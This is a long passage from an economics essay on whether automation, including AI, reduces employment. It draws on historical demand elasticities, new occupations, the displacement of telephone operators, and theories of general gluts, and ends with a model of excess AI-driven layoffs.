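Even then, the rest of the economy may not grow. In 1928, fewer than one in twenty American homes with electricity had an electric refrigerator. By 1940, after years of advertising, installment selling and falling prices, the census found mechanical refrigerators in 44 percent of all homes. Most of that growth took place during the Great Depression, when millions of people were out of work.

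## When does cheaper production raise employment?

Refrigerators spread partly because they became cheaper. A falling price can raise sales without any advertising, and in several industries it once raised sales so much that employers hired more people even as machines took over more of the work. During the nineteenth century, output per hour of labor in American cotton textiles rose nearly thirtyfold, but consumption of cotton cloth rose a hundredfold, so, setting imports aside, the country needed more than three times as much labor to make its cloth.

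In *Automation and Jobs* (2017), the economist James Bessen followed three American industries over a century or more: cotton textiles (including synthetic cloth from 1930), steel and motor vehicles. He compared their output, measured in yards of cloth, tons of steel and number of vehicles, with the number of production workers and their hours. Each industry added workers for decades and later shed them. Mills weaving cotton and synthetic cloth had more than 300,000 production workers in 1958 and 16,000 in 2011. The number in steelworks fell from more than 500,000 to 100,000.

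Textile productivity grew fairly steadily between 1820 and 1995, by an average of 2.9 percent a year, and employment rose for much of that time. A sudden speedup in the improvement of machines therefore does not explain why the job losses began. Bessen concluded that buyers had changed how they responded to lower prices.

### The employment formula

Employment in an industry equals the quantity it makes multiplied by the labor that goes into each unit. Let *a* be the new labor per unit divided by the old, so that *a* is 0.5 if a machine halves the labor. Suppose the price falls in the same proportion. If the price elasticity of demand is *e*, the quantity sold changes by a factor of *a*^(−*e*). Multiplying this by *a*, the change in labor per unit, gives the change in employment:

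employment factor = *a*^(1−*e*)

If labor per unit halves and the elasticity is 2, buyers take four times as much and employment doubles. If the elasticity is 1, they take twice as much and employment stays the same. If it is 0.5, they take 41 percent more, but employment falls to about 71 percent of its old level. (Sales quadruple in the first case because the formula applies the elasticity to each small price cut in turn.)

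With any elasticity between 0 and 1, a price cut therefore raises sales but lowers employment. The formula also implies that faster automation isn't more likely to destroy jobs, contrary to common belief. If the elasticity stays at 2, halving the labor per unit doubles employment, and cutting it to a quarter quadruples employment. But faster automation also lowers prices sooner, and the elasticity may not stay at 2 as they fall.

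### Why demand becomes saturated

Bessen took his explanation from the French engineer Jules Dupuit, who pointed out in 1844 that people value a material differently for different uses. When stone gets cheaper, builders who already use it save money, and others start using it instead of brick or to pave roads.

Suppose the people of a town have 100 possible uses for a yard of cloth, and the value they place on these uses runs evenly from nothing to $10. They buy cloth for every use worth more than the price. Weavers earn $1 an hour and labor is the only cost, so a yard that takes eight hours to make sells for $8.

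| Price per yard | Yards sold | Hours of work per yard | Total hours of work |
|---|---|---|---|
| $8 | 20 | 8 | 160 |
| $5 | 50 | 5 | 250 |
| $2 | 80 | 2 | 160 |
| $1 | 90 | 1 | 90 |

At $8 most uses are too expensive, so a small price cut brings in many new ones, and the elasticity is 4. At $2 people have already covered most of their uses, and the elasticity is only 0.25. As the price falls, the weavers' employment rises and then falls, though nobody's tastes have changed. Bessen proved that several common distributions of values across uses give the same pattern. He used one of them, the lognormal, to estimate the elasticity at the start and end of each industry's record.

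| Industry | Early elasticity | Late elasticity |
|---|---|---|
| Cotton textiles | 2.13 (1810) | 0.02 (1995) |
| Steel | 3.49 (1860) | 0.16 (1982) |
| Motor vehicles | 6.77 (1910) | 0.15 (2007) |

These estimates come from curves that Bessen fitted to consumption and productivity, using productivity as a proxy for price. When he checked the proxy against actual prices, those for cotton and steel had mostly fallen as productivity rose, but he had no suitable price for cars. The curves measure price relative to wages, so the elasticities combine the effect of cheaper goods with that of higher pay. In all three industries, the elasticities clearly fell from well above 1 to almost nothing, and this fall matters more than the exact figures.

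In a shorter essay, also called *Automation and jobs*, Bessen describes how demand for cloth changed as its price fell. In the early nineteenth century, a typical adult owned one set of clothes. When cloth became cheaper, people bought a second set and a third. By the middle of the twentieth century, most had full closets, as well as curtains and upholstered furniture, and a further price cut gave them little reason to buy more, which economists call saturation.

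Marketing could delay saturation by giving people new reasons to buy, as General Motors did when it restyled its cars every year. In textiles, though, the labor in a yard of cloth halves about every 24 years at 2.9 percent a year. Once lower prices stopped raising sales, the mills would have had to double their sales every 24 years by other means just to keep the same workforce on the same hours. The study of 288 television advertisers found that doubling a typical brand's advertising raised its sales by only about 1 percent.

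The earlier growth in employment did not depend on modern marketing either. Cotton consumption rose sharply after American mills adopted the power loom in 1814, long before national magazines or branded packages. Advertising may have helped to sell cars, but the fall in price seems to explain most of the increase in demand for cotton cloth.

### Jevons and the knowledge worker

The economist William Stanley Jevons described a similar effect in *The Coal Question* (1865). He thought more efficient engines and furnaces would make Britain use up its coal sooner, though many people hoped they would make it last longer. If a blast furnace needs less coal for each ton of iron, the iron trade becomes more profitable and attracts new investment. The price of iron then falls, people buy more of it, and the additional furnaces burn more coal than the old ones save. Scottish ironmakers had cut the coal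 they used per ton of iron to less than a third of its former amount, but their total use of coal had risen tenfold.

The employment formula also applies to coal. If greater efficiency explained the whole increase, and the price of iron fell by the same proportion as the coal used to make it, the Scottish figures would imply an elasticity of about 3. This estimate is rough, since railway building would have raised the demand for iron anyway. Jevons made an exception for household fires. He thought families could burn less coal and that most of the coal they saved would stay in the ground, presumably because a house that is already warm needs little extra heat.

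Jevons based his principle partly on how machinery affects employment. He wrote that new machinery throws people out of work "for the moment", but that demand for the cheaper products eventually creates more employment. His example was seamstresses, whose wages had often risen after the sewing machine arrived.

In December 2025, Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, applied the paradox to office work. He predicts that most AI tokens, the small pieces of text that models read and write, will be used for tasks that workers don't do today (quoted in Willison 2025). His examples include software projects nobody would have started and "the marketing campaign that wouldn't have been launched otherwise."

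Lower prices lead to more campaigns if the elasticity of demand for finished campaigns is above zero. If prices fall in step with the human work in each campaign, employment on campaigns rises only if that elasticity is above 1. People must also still do some of the work. Levie argues that they will, because AI agents need managing and somebody has to fit their output into a larger job.

Levie's historical evidence is his estimate, reported by the trade news site PPC Land, that American marketing jobs have grown fivefold since the 1970s, although software let one person do what had once taken several. He got the numbers from an AI model, and they don't separate the effect of cheaper marketing from the growth of the economy. The PPC Land article also mentions farming as a counterexample. Farm productivity rose and food became cheaper, but people didn't eat much more, and agriculture's share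 of American employment fell from 40 percent in 1900 to less than 2 percent in 2024.

PPC Land considers demand for marketing more elastic than demand for food. This is plausible, but PPC Land gives no measurement. It reports that agencies want each account manager to handle 64 clients, up from 35 now. The agencies would then need 83 percent more clients to keep the same number of account managers.

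### What recent data suggest

Software is the best-documented case so far. In *Why AI hasn't killed software developer jobs*, Bessen (2026) calculates that American software output grew about 9.3 percent a year between 2022 and 2025, while output per developer grew 6.0 percent a year. The number of developers rose by more than 400,000 after ChatGPT appeared in late 2022 and reached a record 2.5 million in February 2026.

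These rates would imply an elasticity of about 1.5 if lower prices caused all the growth in output and prices fell as fast as productivity rose. Both assumptions are doubtful. Businesses might have bought more software anyway, and better products would have increased sales even at the same price. The period is also short. Bessen warns that demand for software could become saturated, as demand for cloth did.

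Total employment can also grow while employment falls for particular groups. SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford, cites research by Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, who found that employment of early-career workers in occupations exposed to AI, including software development, has declined notably since 2022.

Several studies measure how customers respond to the price of AI itself. The *Anthropic Economic Index report* (2025) compared businesses' tasks on Claude models and found that, among otherwise similar tasks, a 1 percent higher cost was associated with 0.29 percent less use. *State of AI* (2026), a study of traffic on the model marketplace OpenRouter, also found inelastic demand overall, though total use of some cheap, fast models rose sharply as their prices fell. The average request from coding agents grew from 41,000 tokens in March 2026 to 118,000 in October while prices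 fell, but *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) could not establish that lower prices caused the growth.

The elasticity of 0.29 concerns AI as an input, while Levie's argument is about the work people produce with it, so the two don't necessarily conflict. If AI makes up 2 percent of the cost of a legal review, halving the price of AI makes the review only 1 percent cheaper. Clients would hardly notice, even if they would order many more reviews at half the current price per review.

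Freelance markets provide evidence closer to the price of finished work. *AI and jobs. A review of theory, estimates, and evidence* (2025) describes a study in which, after ChatGPT's release, freelancers in exposed writing occupations got 2 percent fewer jobs per month and earned 5 percent less. In *Using the Tool That Replaces You* (2026), Bangladeshi freelancers describe clients who offered less for design work because AI could supposedly do it. In these trades, lower prices have apparently not brought enough extra orders to make up for the work that clients now do with AI. However, there were too few interviews to show how common this is.

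Other freelancers are doing better. *The Rebundling of Freelance Work in the AI Age* (2026) reports that clients on Upwork budgeted about 52 percent more for fixed-price projects related to AI than for other projects of the same kind posted in the same month. On AI-related hourly contracts, they bought more hours at roughly the usual rate. This shows demand for a new kind of project, but not how much more of it clients would buy if the price fell.

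### Where the formula fails

The formula assumes that prices fall by the same percentage as labor per unit, but they often fall by less. Suppose wages make up 40 percent of a product's price and a machine halves the labor needed to make it. Even if the seller passes on the whole saving, the price falls by only 20 percent. With an elasticity of 2, sales rise by 56 percent and employment falls by 22 percent. Employment would grow only if the elasticity were above 3.1. A seller with little competition may not cut the price at all, and may instead keep the saving as profit or spend it on advertising, as Duke did.

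Faster work on one task may also save little labor on the finished product. *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code* used data on more than 100,000 developers and found that successive AI tools together raised the number of code changes they saved by 180 percent, but the number of software releases by only 30 percent, because people still had to do other steps that slowed the process. Labor per release therefore fell by about a quarter. On that evidence, prices and jobs should have changed less than the 180 percent figure suggests.

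Imports can reduce a country's factory employment even when its people keep buying the product. American textile mills lost 334,000 production workers between 1950 and 2011. Bessen attributes 71 percent of that loss, and 80 percent of the loss in steel, to productivity growing faster than demand. But of the 104,000 textile jobs lost after 1995, he attributes only 35 percent to productivity. Americans were still buying clothes, but foreign factories increasingly sewed them from foreign cloth, so American mills lost their customers.

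The formula also applies only if people still do part of the work. In *AI and Jobs* (2018), Bessen notes that of the 271 occupations in the 1950 census, only one, elevator operator, had disappeared by 2010 mainly because of automation. He expected AI to automate most occupations only partly over the next 10 or 20 years. He would not predict further ahead because markets might become saturated or AI might replace people completely.

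Even partial replacement can raise the elasticity needed to protect jobs. *Displacement Is Endogenous* (2026) simulated a labor market in which firms could fill positions with AI workers. The simple formula predicts more jobs at an elasticity of 1.5, but unemployment rose by 7.2 percentage points because firms that couldn't expand enough used AI to replace people. At an elasticity of 4, it rose by only 0.7 points. AI did about a third of the work in both cases.

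Finally, the formula covers only one industry. When the elasticity is 0.5 and the price halves, buyers spend 29 percent less on the product, and spending the savings elsewhere may create jobs that the formula doesn't count. Bessen looked for differences between industries in American data on computer use from 1984 to 2007. Computer use was associated with job losses of about 3 percent a year in manufacturing, where he expected demand to be more saturated, and with job growth of about 1 percent a year in other industries. But when he controlled for permanent differences between industries, computer use was associated with job losses in both groups, and the losses were larger in manufacturing.

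## Did new occupations arise, and who filled them?

In 1870 about 785,000 Americans worked in wholesale and retail trade. By 1950 the number was 9.6 million, twelve times as many, while the number producing goods on farms and in mines and factories had grown less than threefold. These figures and the table's data on the shift come from the economist Harold Barger's study of census returns, *Distribution's Growing Share of the Labor Force* (1955).

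| | 1870 | 1890 | 1910 | 1920 | 1930 | 1950 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People in trade (millions) | 0.8 | 1.8 | 3.4 | 4.1 | 6.1 | 9.6 |
| Share of labor force | 6.1% | 7.7% | 9.3% | 9.9% | 12.9% | 16.4% |
| People in trade per 1,000 producing goods | 88 | 119 | 161 | 173 | 271 | 407 |

Trade's share of the labor force rose 3.8 percentage points in the fifty years when firms built national brands, mail-order houses and sales forces. It rose another 6.5 points in the next thirty years, when the number of people producing goods hardly changed.

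Barger's tables include advertising workers in trade but don't count them separately, so they can't show how many of the new jobs were in marketing. They also omit some workers in manufacturers' own sales offices, because the census counted them under manufacturing. Most of the 9.6 million would have been in shops and warehouses.

### Why trade needed so many people

The number of workers an industry needs depends on how much it handles, how much labor each unit takes, and how many hours each person works. Barger's *Productivity and Its Measurement* (1955) used these three factors to break down the growth of trade between 1869 and 1949. The number of workers grew by 2.9 percent a year in trade and 1.0 percent in goods production.

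Trade's faster output growth accounts for only 0.2 percentage points a year of the gap in employment growth between trade and goods production. Shorter hours account for another 0.3 points. The average working week in trade fell from 66 hours to 44, a bigger cut than in goods production, so shops needed more people to do the same work. Slower productivity growth explains the remaining three-quarters of the gap. Output per hour rose by 2.6 percent a year in goods production but only 1.0 percent in trade.

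Over eighty years, the output of an hour's work grew to about six times its starting level in goods production and about two and a half times in trade. If trade had kept pace, about 4 million people could have handled the same goods in 1950.

Most of the shift of workers into trade happened because machines raised output per worker far more in factories than in shops. A cigarette machine could replace forty or more rollers, but a grocer still served customers one at a time. More people were therefore needed to sell the additional goods, whether or not advertising had created the demand for them. Higher output creates jobs in this way only if selling is hard to mechanize, which may no longer be true with AI.

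Barger's measure may understate productivity because it leaves out improvements in service. Stores began to offer free trials, returns and repairs, and a store that hires more salespeople to persuade customers may sell fewer goods per worker. Barger thought distributors did somewhat more for each item than before, but doubted that this distorted the figures much. Even with the extra service, selling a given quantity of goods took about 60 percent less labor in 1949 than in 1869, so trade's growth did not come from needing more labor to sell each item.

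Producers had once done some of the merchants' work themselves. A farmer who sold his own eggs was distributing goods, but the census counted him only as a farmer. As producers left more of this work to merchants, the share of the country's output that went through wholesalers and shops rose by more than 40 percent.

The new jobs in trade paid fairly well. Barger estimated that average hourly earnings, including those of the self-employed, were 18 percent higher in trade than in goods production in both 1869 and 1939. Low earnings on farms probably explain part of the gap.

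Barger found no mass migration from farms and factories into shops. He thought the fastest-growing industries probably drew most of their workers from people just entering the labor force. A shrinking industry could reduce its workforce by not replacing those who left.

### Which tasks machines removed

In 1894 Congress asked Carroll Wright, the Commissioner of Labor, to find out how machinery had changed work. It wanted the answer soon because the men who remembered the old methods were "fast passing away". Wright's agents took five years. For each of 672 products, they compared a producer who made it by hand with one who made it by machine. The products were narrowly defined, such as men's medium-grade calf shoes with single soles and soft box toes. The agents listed every task in order, recorded who did it and how long it took, and matched the hand tasks to the machine tasks.

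Wright thought the results were too complicated to add up. More than a century later, Atack, Margo and Rhode (2019) used a computer to analyze 610 of the manufactured products in *“Automation” of Manufacturing in the Late Nineteenth Century*.

A shoemaker performed 72 tasks to make those calf shoes, and a factory performed 173. The shoemaker traced each customer's feet and then spent 54 minutes carving a pair of lasts, the wooden forms that give shoes their shape. The factory skipped both steps and bought standard lasts, which it could use for thousands of pairs. But it split leather sorting into eight tasks, and it needed people to keep the steam engine running and box the finished shoes.

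Across all 610 products, only 4.4 percent of hand tasks vanished. About two-thirds had a single counterpart in the factory, and steam or water power drove nearly half of those. Factories split or combined the rest. A third of factory tasks were new. Running the steam engines accounted for about 15 percent of the new tasks, and supervising, inspecting, finishing and packing for another 20 percent.

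The new tasks included preparing goods for distant buyers, which a blacksmith selling to his neighbors did not have to do. *The Division of Labor and Economies of Scale*, an earlier draft by Atack, Margo and Rhode (2014), describes how two men made a plow by hand in 11 operations. The factory had 52 workers and 97 tasks, including nailing boxes together, packing the plows and shipping them.

On average, factories needed only one-seventh of the labor time. Suppose a batch of goods took 700 hours by hand and 100 by machine. On the survey's averages, the tasks that vanished had taken about 21 of the 700 hours, and the new tasks took about 16 of the 100. Atack and colleagues compare the two shares, 3 percent and 16 percent, and conclude that new tasks raised the demand for labor on balance. Measured in hours per batch, however, the new tasks added slightly less work than the vanished tasks had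 required, and far less than the 600 hours that the factory saved.

Factory employment could therefore grow only if factories sold many more batches, at least seven times as many in this example. They evidently sold far more, since Barger's tables show the number of people in manufacturing and the hand trades rising from 2.2 million in 1870 to 6.3 million in 1900. The added jobs came from the growth in sales rather than from the new tasks, which changed what people did at work.

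Wright's agents did not choose the survey's products at random, so the averages may not hold for manufacturing as a whole. They timed only production and its supervision, which leaves out the salesmen and most of the office staff. They also compared workplaces rather than following workers, so the survey does not show what became of the shoemakers.

Many craftsmen probably didn't want the factory jobs. Someone who could make a whole shoe and run a small business had little use for those skills in a factory, where the typical worker did a single task and could learn it quickly. Blacksmiths who could not compete with factory-made plows and rakes turned to repairs or closed. By the end of the century, so few still made goods that the manufacturing census stopped counting blacksmithing as an industry. Atack, Margo and Rhode, in *Deskilling*, attribute only 7 to 15 percent of this loss of skill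 to machinery powered by steam and water.

### How to count new kinds of jobs

New work means job titles or specialties that did not exist at an earlier census. *New Frontiers* (Autor, Chin and colleagues, 2024) traces it from 1940 to 2018 using the Census Bureau's internal index of about 35,000 job titles. Americans describe their jobs to the Bureau in their own words, and coders look up each description in the index and assign it to one of several hundred occupations. When a title missing from the index keeps appearing, managers decide whether it is distinct and common enough to add.

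Autor and colleagues compared each edition of the index with the one before and threw out titles that only reworded existing ones. "Software applications developer", for example, didn't count as new because the index already had "software developer". The new titles included airplane designer and tattooer in 1950, mental-health counselor in 1970, conference planner in 1990 and wind turbine technician in 2010.

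The index can add an occupation long after people start doing it. Orville and Wilbur Wright gave their occupation as bicycle merchant in the census of 1900 and as aeroplane inventor in 1910, but "airplane designer" did not enter the index until 1950. A new title also doesn't always mean a new activity. People gave manicures long before the index added "fingernail technician" in 2000. And because the Bureau seldom removes old titles, the index can't show how many kinds of jobs have disappeared.

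The best-known result is that about 60 percent of American workers in 2018 had job titles that did not exist in 1940. The share was 74 percent among professionals and 46 percent among production workers. This would support David George's claim that most jobs created since 1940 are new kinds of jobs.

However, the 60 percent is an estimate, because the Bureau doesn't report how many people hold each title. Autor and colleagues assumed that if 10 of an occupation's 200 titles were new, 5 percent of its workers held them. The actual share could be much lower or higher.

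The same economists later got access to workers' own descriptions of their jobs in a confidential government survey. In *What Makes New Work Different from More Work?*, Autor, Chin and colleagues (2026) matched each description to the closest title in the index and found that 18.3 percent of workers between 2011 and 2023 held titles introduced since 1970. The earlier method would have put the share at about a third.

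If the 60 percent figure is too high by the same proportion, the true figure is also about a third. The error may be smaller, because the new count is deliberately cautious and the oldest of the new titles have had longer to attract workers. But the claim that most Americans now do kinds of work unknown in 1940 is much less certain than people who quote it usually suggest.

### Inventions that add work and inventions that replace it

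Autor and colleagues call an invention automation if it takes over tasks that workers do, and augmentation if it improves or extends what workers produce. To tell the two apart, they compared the text of American patents issued between 1920 and 2018 with two descriptions of each occupation.

One description came from a government dictionary of the tasks workers do in each job. A patent that closely resembles this description probably automates some of those tasks. For instance, a 1976 patent for automatic mail-processing equipment matched the work of mail handlers. The other description came from the job titles in the census index, which give more information about what an occupation provides. A 1999 patent for strengthening and repairing fingernails matched the group that includes fingernail technicians, so it counted as augmentation.

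Autor and colleagues compared patents with occupations by giving each word a position in a mathematical space, with related words close together, so a patent could match an occupation even when the two texts used different words. They kept the closest 15 percent of matches in each decade and gave more weight to patents that later inventors cited often.

The same patent can automate one job and augment another, and occupations with many automation patents usually had many augmentation patents too. But elevator operators and telegraph operators faced much more automation than augmentation between 1940 and 1980. After 1980, managers and specialists in marketing, advertising and public relations were among those who faced somewhat more augmentation than automation.

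New job titles appeared mostly in occupations where technology augmented the work. An occupation with 10 percent more augmenting patents gained new titles about 2 percent faster over a decade, while automating patents had no clear effect after controlling for augmentation.

The link might not be causal, since a booming occupation could attract both inventors and new specialties. Autor and colleagues therefore looked at breakthrough patents from twenty years earlier, which differed from the patents before them and resembled those that came after. Breakthroughs lead to waves of later inventions, and their timing is hard to predict. The results were similar when the researchers used only the variation in later patents that these breakthroughs explained.

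The two kinds of invention also had opposite effects on employment. With the breakthrough method, 10 percent more augmentation raised an occupation's employment by about 0.4 percent over a decade, and 10 percent more automation lowered it by about the same amount. The effects were smaller in simpler comparisons.

Automation appears to have reduced the demand for labor more strongly since 1980 than in the forty years before, while augmentation has not raised it any more than it did then. Augmentation has also produced fewer new job titles, with the same 10 percent increase in augmentation going with 2.6 percent more new titles per decade before 1980 and 1.4 percent more after. Autor and colleagues warn that their measures of exposure are too imprecise to settle whether the balance between automation and augmentation has shifted. If it has, relying on the decades after the Second World War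 would overstate how much new technology helps employment now.

Between 1940 and 1980, many new jobs were in factories and offices and paid middling wages. Since 1980, most have been well-paid professional jobs or, to a lesser extent, badly paid service jobs. People without a college education have mostly found their new work in the service jobs.

### New demand as a source of new jobs

New occupations can also arise because people want more of something, without any invention. This matters for the argument from marketing's history that new demand creates new occupations.

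Autor and colleagues tested whether demand affects how quickly occupations gain new titles, using two changes in demand that had little to do with the workers affected. The first was the surge of Chinese imports after 1990, which took customers from many American manufacturers. Occupations that depended on those manufacturers gained new titles more slowly. The same occupations had not slowed in this way in the 1970s and 1980s, so the imports were probably the cause.

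The second shift in demand came from the changing age of the American population. People of different ages buy different things, so the researchers could use changes in the size of each age group to predict which industries would gain customers. A 10 percent larger predicted rise in demand went with new job titles appearing 1.5 to 1.8 percent faster. This helps explain new kinds of jobs for waiters, housekeepers and practical nurses, whose work inventors had done little to augment.

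Government orders had a similar effect during the Second World War. In the 2026 follow-up, the researchers compared counties that got large government-funded war plants with similar counties that got none. In 1940 the two groups had the same share of workers in new job titles. By 1950 the share was 0.35 percentage points higher in the counties with plants, and the gap was about twice as large in manufacturing. Many of the people in these jobs had lived in the county before the plant came.

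A gap of 0.35 points is small, but only 7.2 percent of workers in 1950 held job titles introduced since 1930. These studies are good evidence that more demand brings new specialties as well as more of the old jobs. But that demand came from an aging population and a war, so they don't show whether advertisers can produce the same effect.

### Who gets the new work and what it pays

New work goes disproportionately to young and well-educated people. In the 2011–2023 survey, workers with advanced degrees were 2.9 percentage points more likely to hold a new title than high school graduates of the same age in the same detailed occupation, industry and county. Workers under 30 were the most likely to be in new work, and those aged 55 to 64 the least. Both patterns also held in 1950, when far more of the new titles were in factories and offices. City dwellers were also more likely to be in new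 work in both periods.

Workers with new job titles earned about 17 percent more on average than other workers. Most of that gap arose because new titles are more common in occupations that already pay well. Compared with similar people in the same occupation, industry and county, workers with new titles earned only 1.8 percent more. The advantage was 3.8 percent for titles linked to new technology and 1.0 percent for the rest.

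The pay advantage of new job titles also seems to fade. Workers in titles introduced after 2000 earned nearly 5 percent more than similar workers in old ones. For titles from 1980 to 2000 the difference was 1.6 percent, and for titles from the 1970s it had disappeared. Autor and colleagues think that new work pays more because few people can do it at first, and that pay falls back as others learn to do it.

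The survey can't rule out that more capable people choose new work and would have earned more anyway, but records that follow individuals from 1940 to 1950 make this less likely to be the whole explanation. People who had been in new work in 1940 earned more in 1950 than others with the same earlier pay, even after the researchers allowed for whether they were still in new work. Of those who had been in new work in 1940, 19 percent were in new work in 1950, compared with about 7 percent of those who had been in older kinds of jobs.

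These studies describe the people who got new jobs, but it is possible that few of them had lost old ones. A middle-aged worker without a degree whose job disappears belongs to the groups least likely to move into new work.

### The telephone operators

In the early twentieth century, telephone operator was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected calls by hand, and at one time they made up more than half of the workforce at AT&T, which ran most of the telephone network. Between 1920 and 1940, AT&T installed mechanical switches in over half of the network. Some cities got the switches years before others, so Feigenbaum and Gross (2024) could compare young women in cities that had just automated with those in cities that had not, in *Answering the Call of Automation*.

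In a typical city, the number of telephone operators fell by 50 to 80 percent within a decade of the switch to dial telephones. Yet young women who reached working age afterward were as likely to have a job as those who came before them. More of them went into office work, which required similar levels of skill, and into less skilled service jobs. Some of these jobs were in new categories of work.

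The women who were already operators did worse. Feigenbaum and Gross used family-history records to follow them from one census to the next, which is otherwise difficult because many women changed their surnames when they married. Ten years later, former operators in the automated cities were more likely to be in lower-paying occupations or to have stopped working.

A study that counted only jobs, or only the employment rate of young women, would have missed this loss. Barger's figures would miss such losses too. If growing industries mostly hired people who were starting out, total employment could rise for decades while many displaced workers never recovered their old earnings. Durham's cigarette industry kept growing after Duke's hand rollers lost their jobs, but few of the rollers shared in its growth.

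AT&T automated slowly. Inventors had developed mechanical switching in the 1880s, but AT&T did not begin to adopt it until the late 1910s. Feigenbaum and Gross (2021) point out in *Organizational and Economic Obstacles to Automation* that the company took nearly a century to replace its operators. Young women therefore had plenty of time to choose other work.

If a tenth of the operators left every year for their own reasons, AT&T could have cut their number by 65 percent in ten years without dismissing anyone. The same cut in one year would have put more than half of them out of work. The gradual pace was much less help to an operator whose own city had just switched to automatic dialing.

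## Can automation leave firms with more output than customers can buy?

When a telephone operator lost her job, the shops where she had spent her wages sold less. AT&T itself would have lost few sales, because its operators were a tiny part of its market. But if most employers replaced workers with machines at the same time, they would cut their own customers' incomes.

The surpluses of the 1880s and 1890s were mostly in particular industries. A steelmaker who could not sell his rails at a profit could in principle have invested his next dollar in making something people wanted more. In a general glut, he would have had no better investment, because sellers of nearly everything cannot find enough buyers at prices that cover their costs.

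### Why production might pay for itself

In *A Treatise on Political Economy* (1803), the French economist Jean-Baptiste Say argued that making one product opens a market for others. He imagined a merchant who complains that he wants money for his woollen cloth, not other people's goods. Say replied that the merchant's customers can get money only by selling something of their own. A farmer buys more cloth after a good harvest and none if the crop fails. The merchant wants the money only to buy materials or food.

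Say thought that if cloth piles up unsold, either weavers have made too much of it or other people have made too little to exchange for it. He concluded that some other product must then be scarce and unusually profitable, and that producers will move into it unless a government or a monopoly stops them. When English manufacturers flooded Brazil with goods, Say blamed Brazil's low output, its monopolies and England's import duties rather than English overproduction.

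This would leave little for marketing to do. Say thought that encouraging people to consume did not help trade, because the difficulty was in "supplying the means, not in stimulating the desire". In the popular story of Duke and the cigarette machine, stimulating desire solved the problem.

People often shorten Say's argument to "supply creates its own demand", but Say never wrote those words, according to a 1998 New York Times article by Louis Uchitelle quoted in Freedom Circle's *Jean-Baptiste Say*. Some versions of the slogan are true only by definition. In Advisorpedia's *When Supply Outruns Demand*, Joe makes shoes and hopes to swap them for Sally's pizza. If they don't trade, Joe keeps the shoes and so counts as demanding them himself. Supply then always equals demand, but a company with a warehouse full of unsold shoes still needs money to pay its workers.

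Say's argument implies that the output of an automated factory still becomes somebody's income. Workers may get less of it and owners more, but the total need not shrink. Whether the goods sell depends on what the owners do with the money. Say assumed that anyone who received money would be eager to spend it, since money, like goods, can lose value.

### When people save instead

In *Principles of Political Economy*, the English economist Thomas Malthus put more weight on demand. Suppose a manufacturer spends £100 on making 1,200 yards of calico. If the calico sells for £120, he earns 20 percent, and if it sells for £110, he earns 10 percent. The cloth and its cost are the same in both cases, so the difference in profit comes only from the market.

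Malthus thought this could happen to a whole country. Landlords and manufacturers who cut their spending to build more workshops add to the supply of goods while buying fewer of them. In a passage that John Maynard Keynes quoted a century later, Malthus asked what would happen to demand if people consumed only bread and water for half a year. He suggested that landlords and capitalists might sometimes remedy a slump by consuming more.

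Few economists took this up until 1889, when John Hobson, a former schoolteacher, and A. F. Mummery, a businessman, published *The Physiology of Industry*. The book argued that saving adds to the country's factories and machines while reducing purchases of what they make, so too much saving leads to general overproduction. A professor who read it thought it about as rational as trying to prove the earth flat, and a London board that organized public lectures refused to let Hobson teach economics.

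In 1893 Hobson set out the usual reply to worries about machinery, that it lowers prices and so raises sales enough to create more work than before. But if customers save the money they gain from lower prices instead of spending it, the extra sales don't appear.

Hobson and Mummery believed that excess savings would turn into unneeded factories, but Keynes, in *The General Theory of Employment, Interest and Money* (1936), thought firms would usually decline to build them. Someone who decides not to have dinner today has not ordered a dinner, or a pair of boots, for next week. The restaurant loses a sale, and no other business gets an order to make up for it.

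Suppose firms produce goods worth $100 and pay out $100 in wages and profits. Households always save a fifth of their income, so they spend $80. If firms also want $20 worth of new machines and buildings, everything sells. If they want only $15 worth, goods worth $5 go unsold, and firms cut production. Households then earn and spend less, so firms cut production again. Production stops falling at $75, where households save the $15 that firms want to invest, so a $5 drop in investment has reduced output by $25.

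In this example, people lose their jobs without any new technology. In a 1930 essay, Keynes had described "technological unemployment," which occurs when people find ways to save labor faster than they find new uses for it. He expected it to be temporary, but the unemployment he described in 1936 could last, because a firm with weak sales has no reason to hire. AI could cause both kinds of unemployment at once.

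### What persuasion could not do in the 1930s

A committee of prominent Americans called people's wants "almost insatiable", and a few years later about a quarter of American workers were unemployed. The country still had the factories, brands, magazines and salesmen of the 1920s, and people whose shoes had worn out presumably still wanted new ones.

In a hypothetical town, 100 families each earn and spend $1,000 a year. If 25 of them lose their jobs and can spend only $200 each, sellers lose $20,000 in sales. To make up for it, each of the other 75 families would have to spend $267 more, or 27 percent more than it earns. For a typical brand in the study of 288 television advertisers, doubling the advertising would have raised sales by far less than that.

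The Depression was an imperfect test of advertising, because firms also cut their advertising budgets as sales fell. Some industries, such as refrigerator manufacturing, grew anyway. But an advertisement can work only on people who have money or credit, and the families who had stopped buying often had neither.

### How layoffs could become a trap

*The AI Layoff Trap*, a March 2026 paper by Brett Hemenway Falk and Gerry Tsoukalas, presents a mathematical model of a demand externality, in which one firm's layoffs reduce other firms' sales and the first firm does not count that loss. In the model, several identical firms in one industry, whose workers are also their customers, decide what share of their tasks to hand over to AI. The result depends on four quantities.

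- *s* is the cost saved per task, which equals the wage minus the price of AI.
- *l* is the spending that the industry loses per automated task. It equals the wage, times the share of wages that workers spend on the industry's products, times the share of lost income that new jobs or benefits don't replace.
- *k* is the integration cost. Converting the easiest task costs nothing, converting the hardest costs *k*, and the cost rises evenly in between.
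- *N* is the number of firms.

A firm that automates a task keeps the whole saving, *s*. Its former worker's lost spending is spread over all the firms, so its own sales fall by only *l*/*N*. It goes on automating until the next task would cost as much to convert as the firm would gain:

share automated by competing firms = (*s* − *l*/*N*) / *k*

If the firms decided together to maximize their combined profit, they would count the whole loss of sales:

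share automated by firms acting jointly = (*s* − *l*) / *k*

Subtracting the joint share from the competitive one gives the excess automation:

excess = *l*(1 − 1/*N*) / *k*

These formulas hold as long as both shares are between 0 and 100 percent.

Suppose a task costs $1 in wages or 30 cents with AI, so *s* is 70 cents. Workers spend 50 percent of their wages on the industry's products, and new jobs or benefits replace 30 percent of the wages they lose. Each automated task then reduces the industry's sales by 35 cents ($1 × 0.5 × 0.7). Suppose also that *k* is $1 and there are ten firms.

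Each firm saves 70 cents per task converted and loses 3.5 cents, a tenth of the 35 cents. It therefore converts every task that costs less than 66.5 cents to convert, which is 66.5 percent of them. Acting jointly, the firms would count the full 35 cents and stop at 35 percent, so the excess from acting separately is 31.5 percentage points.

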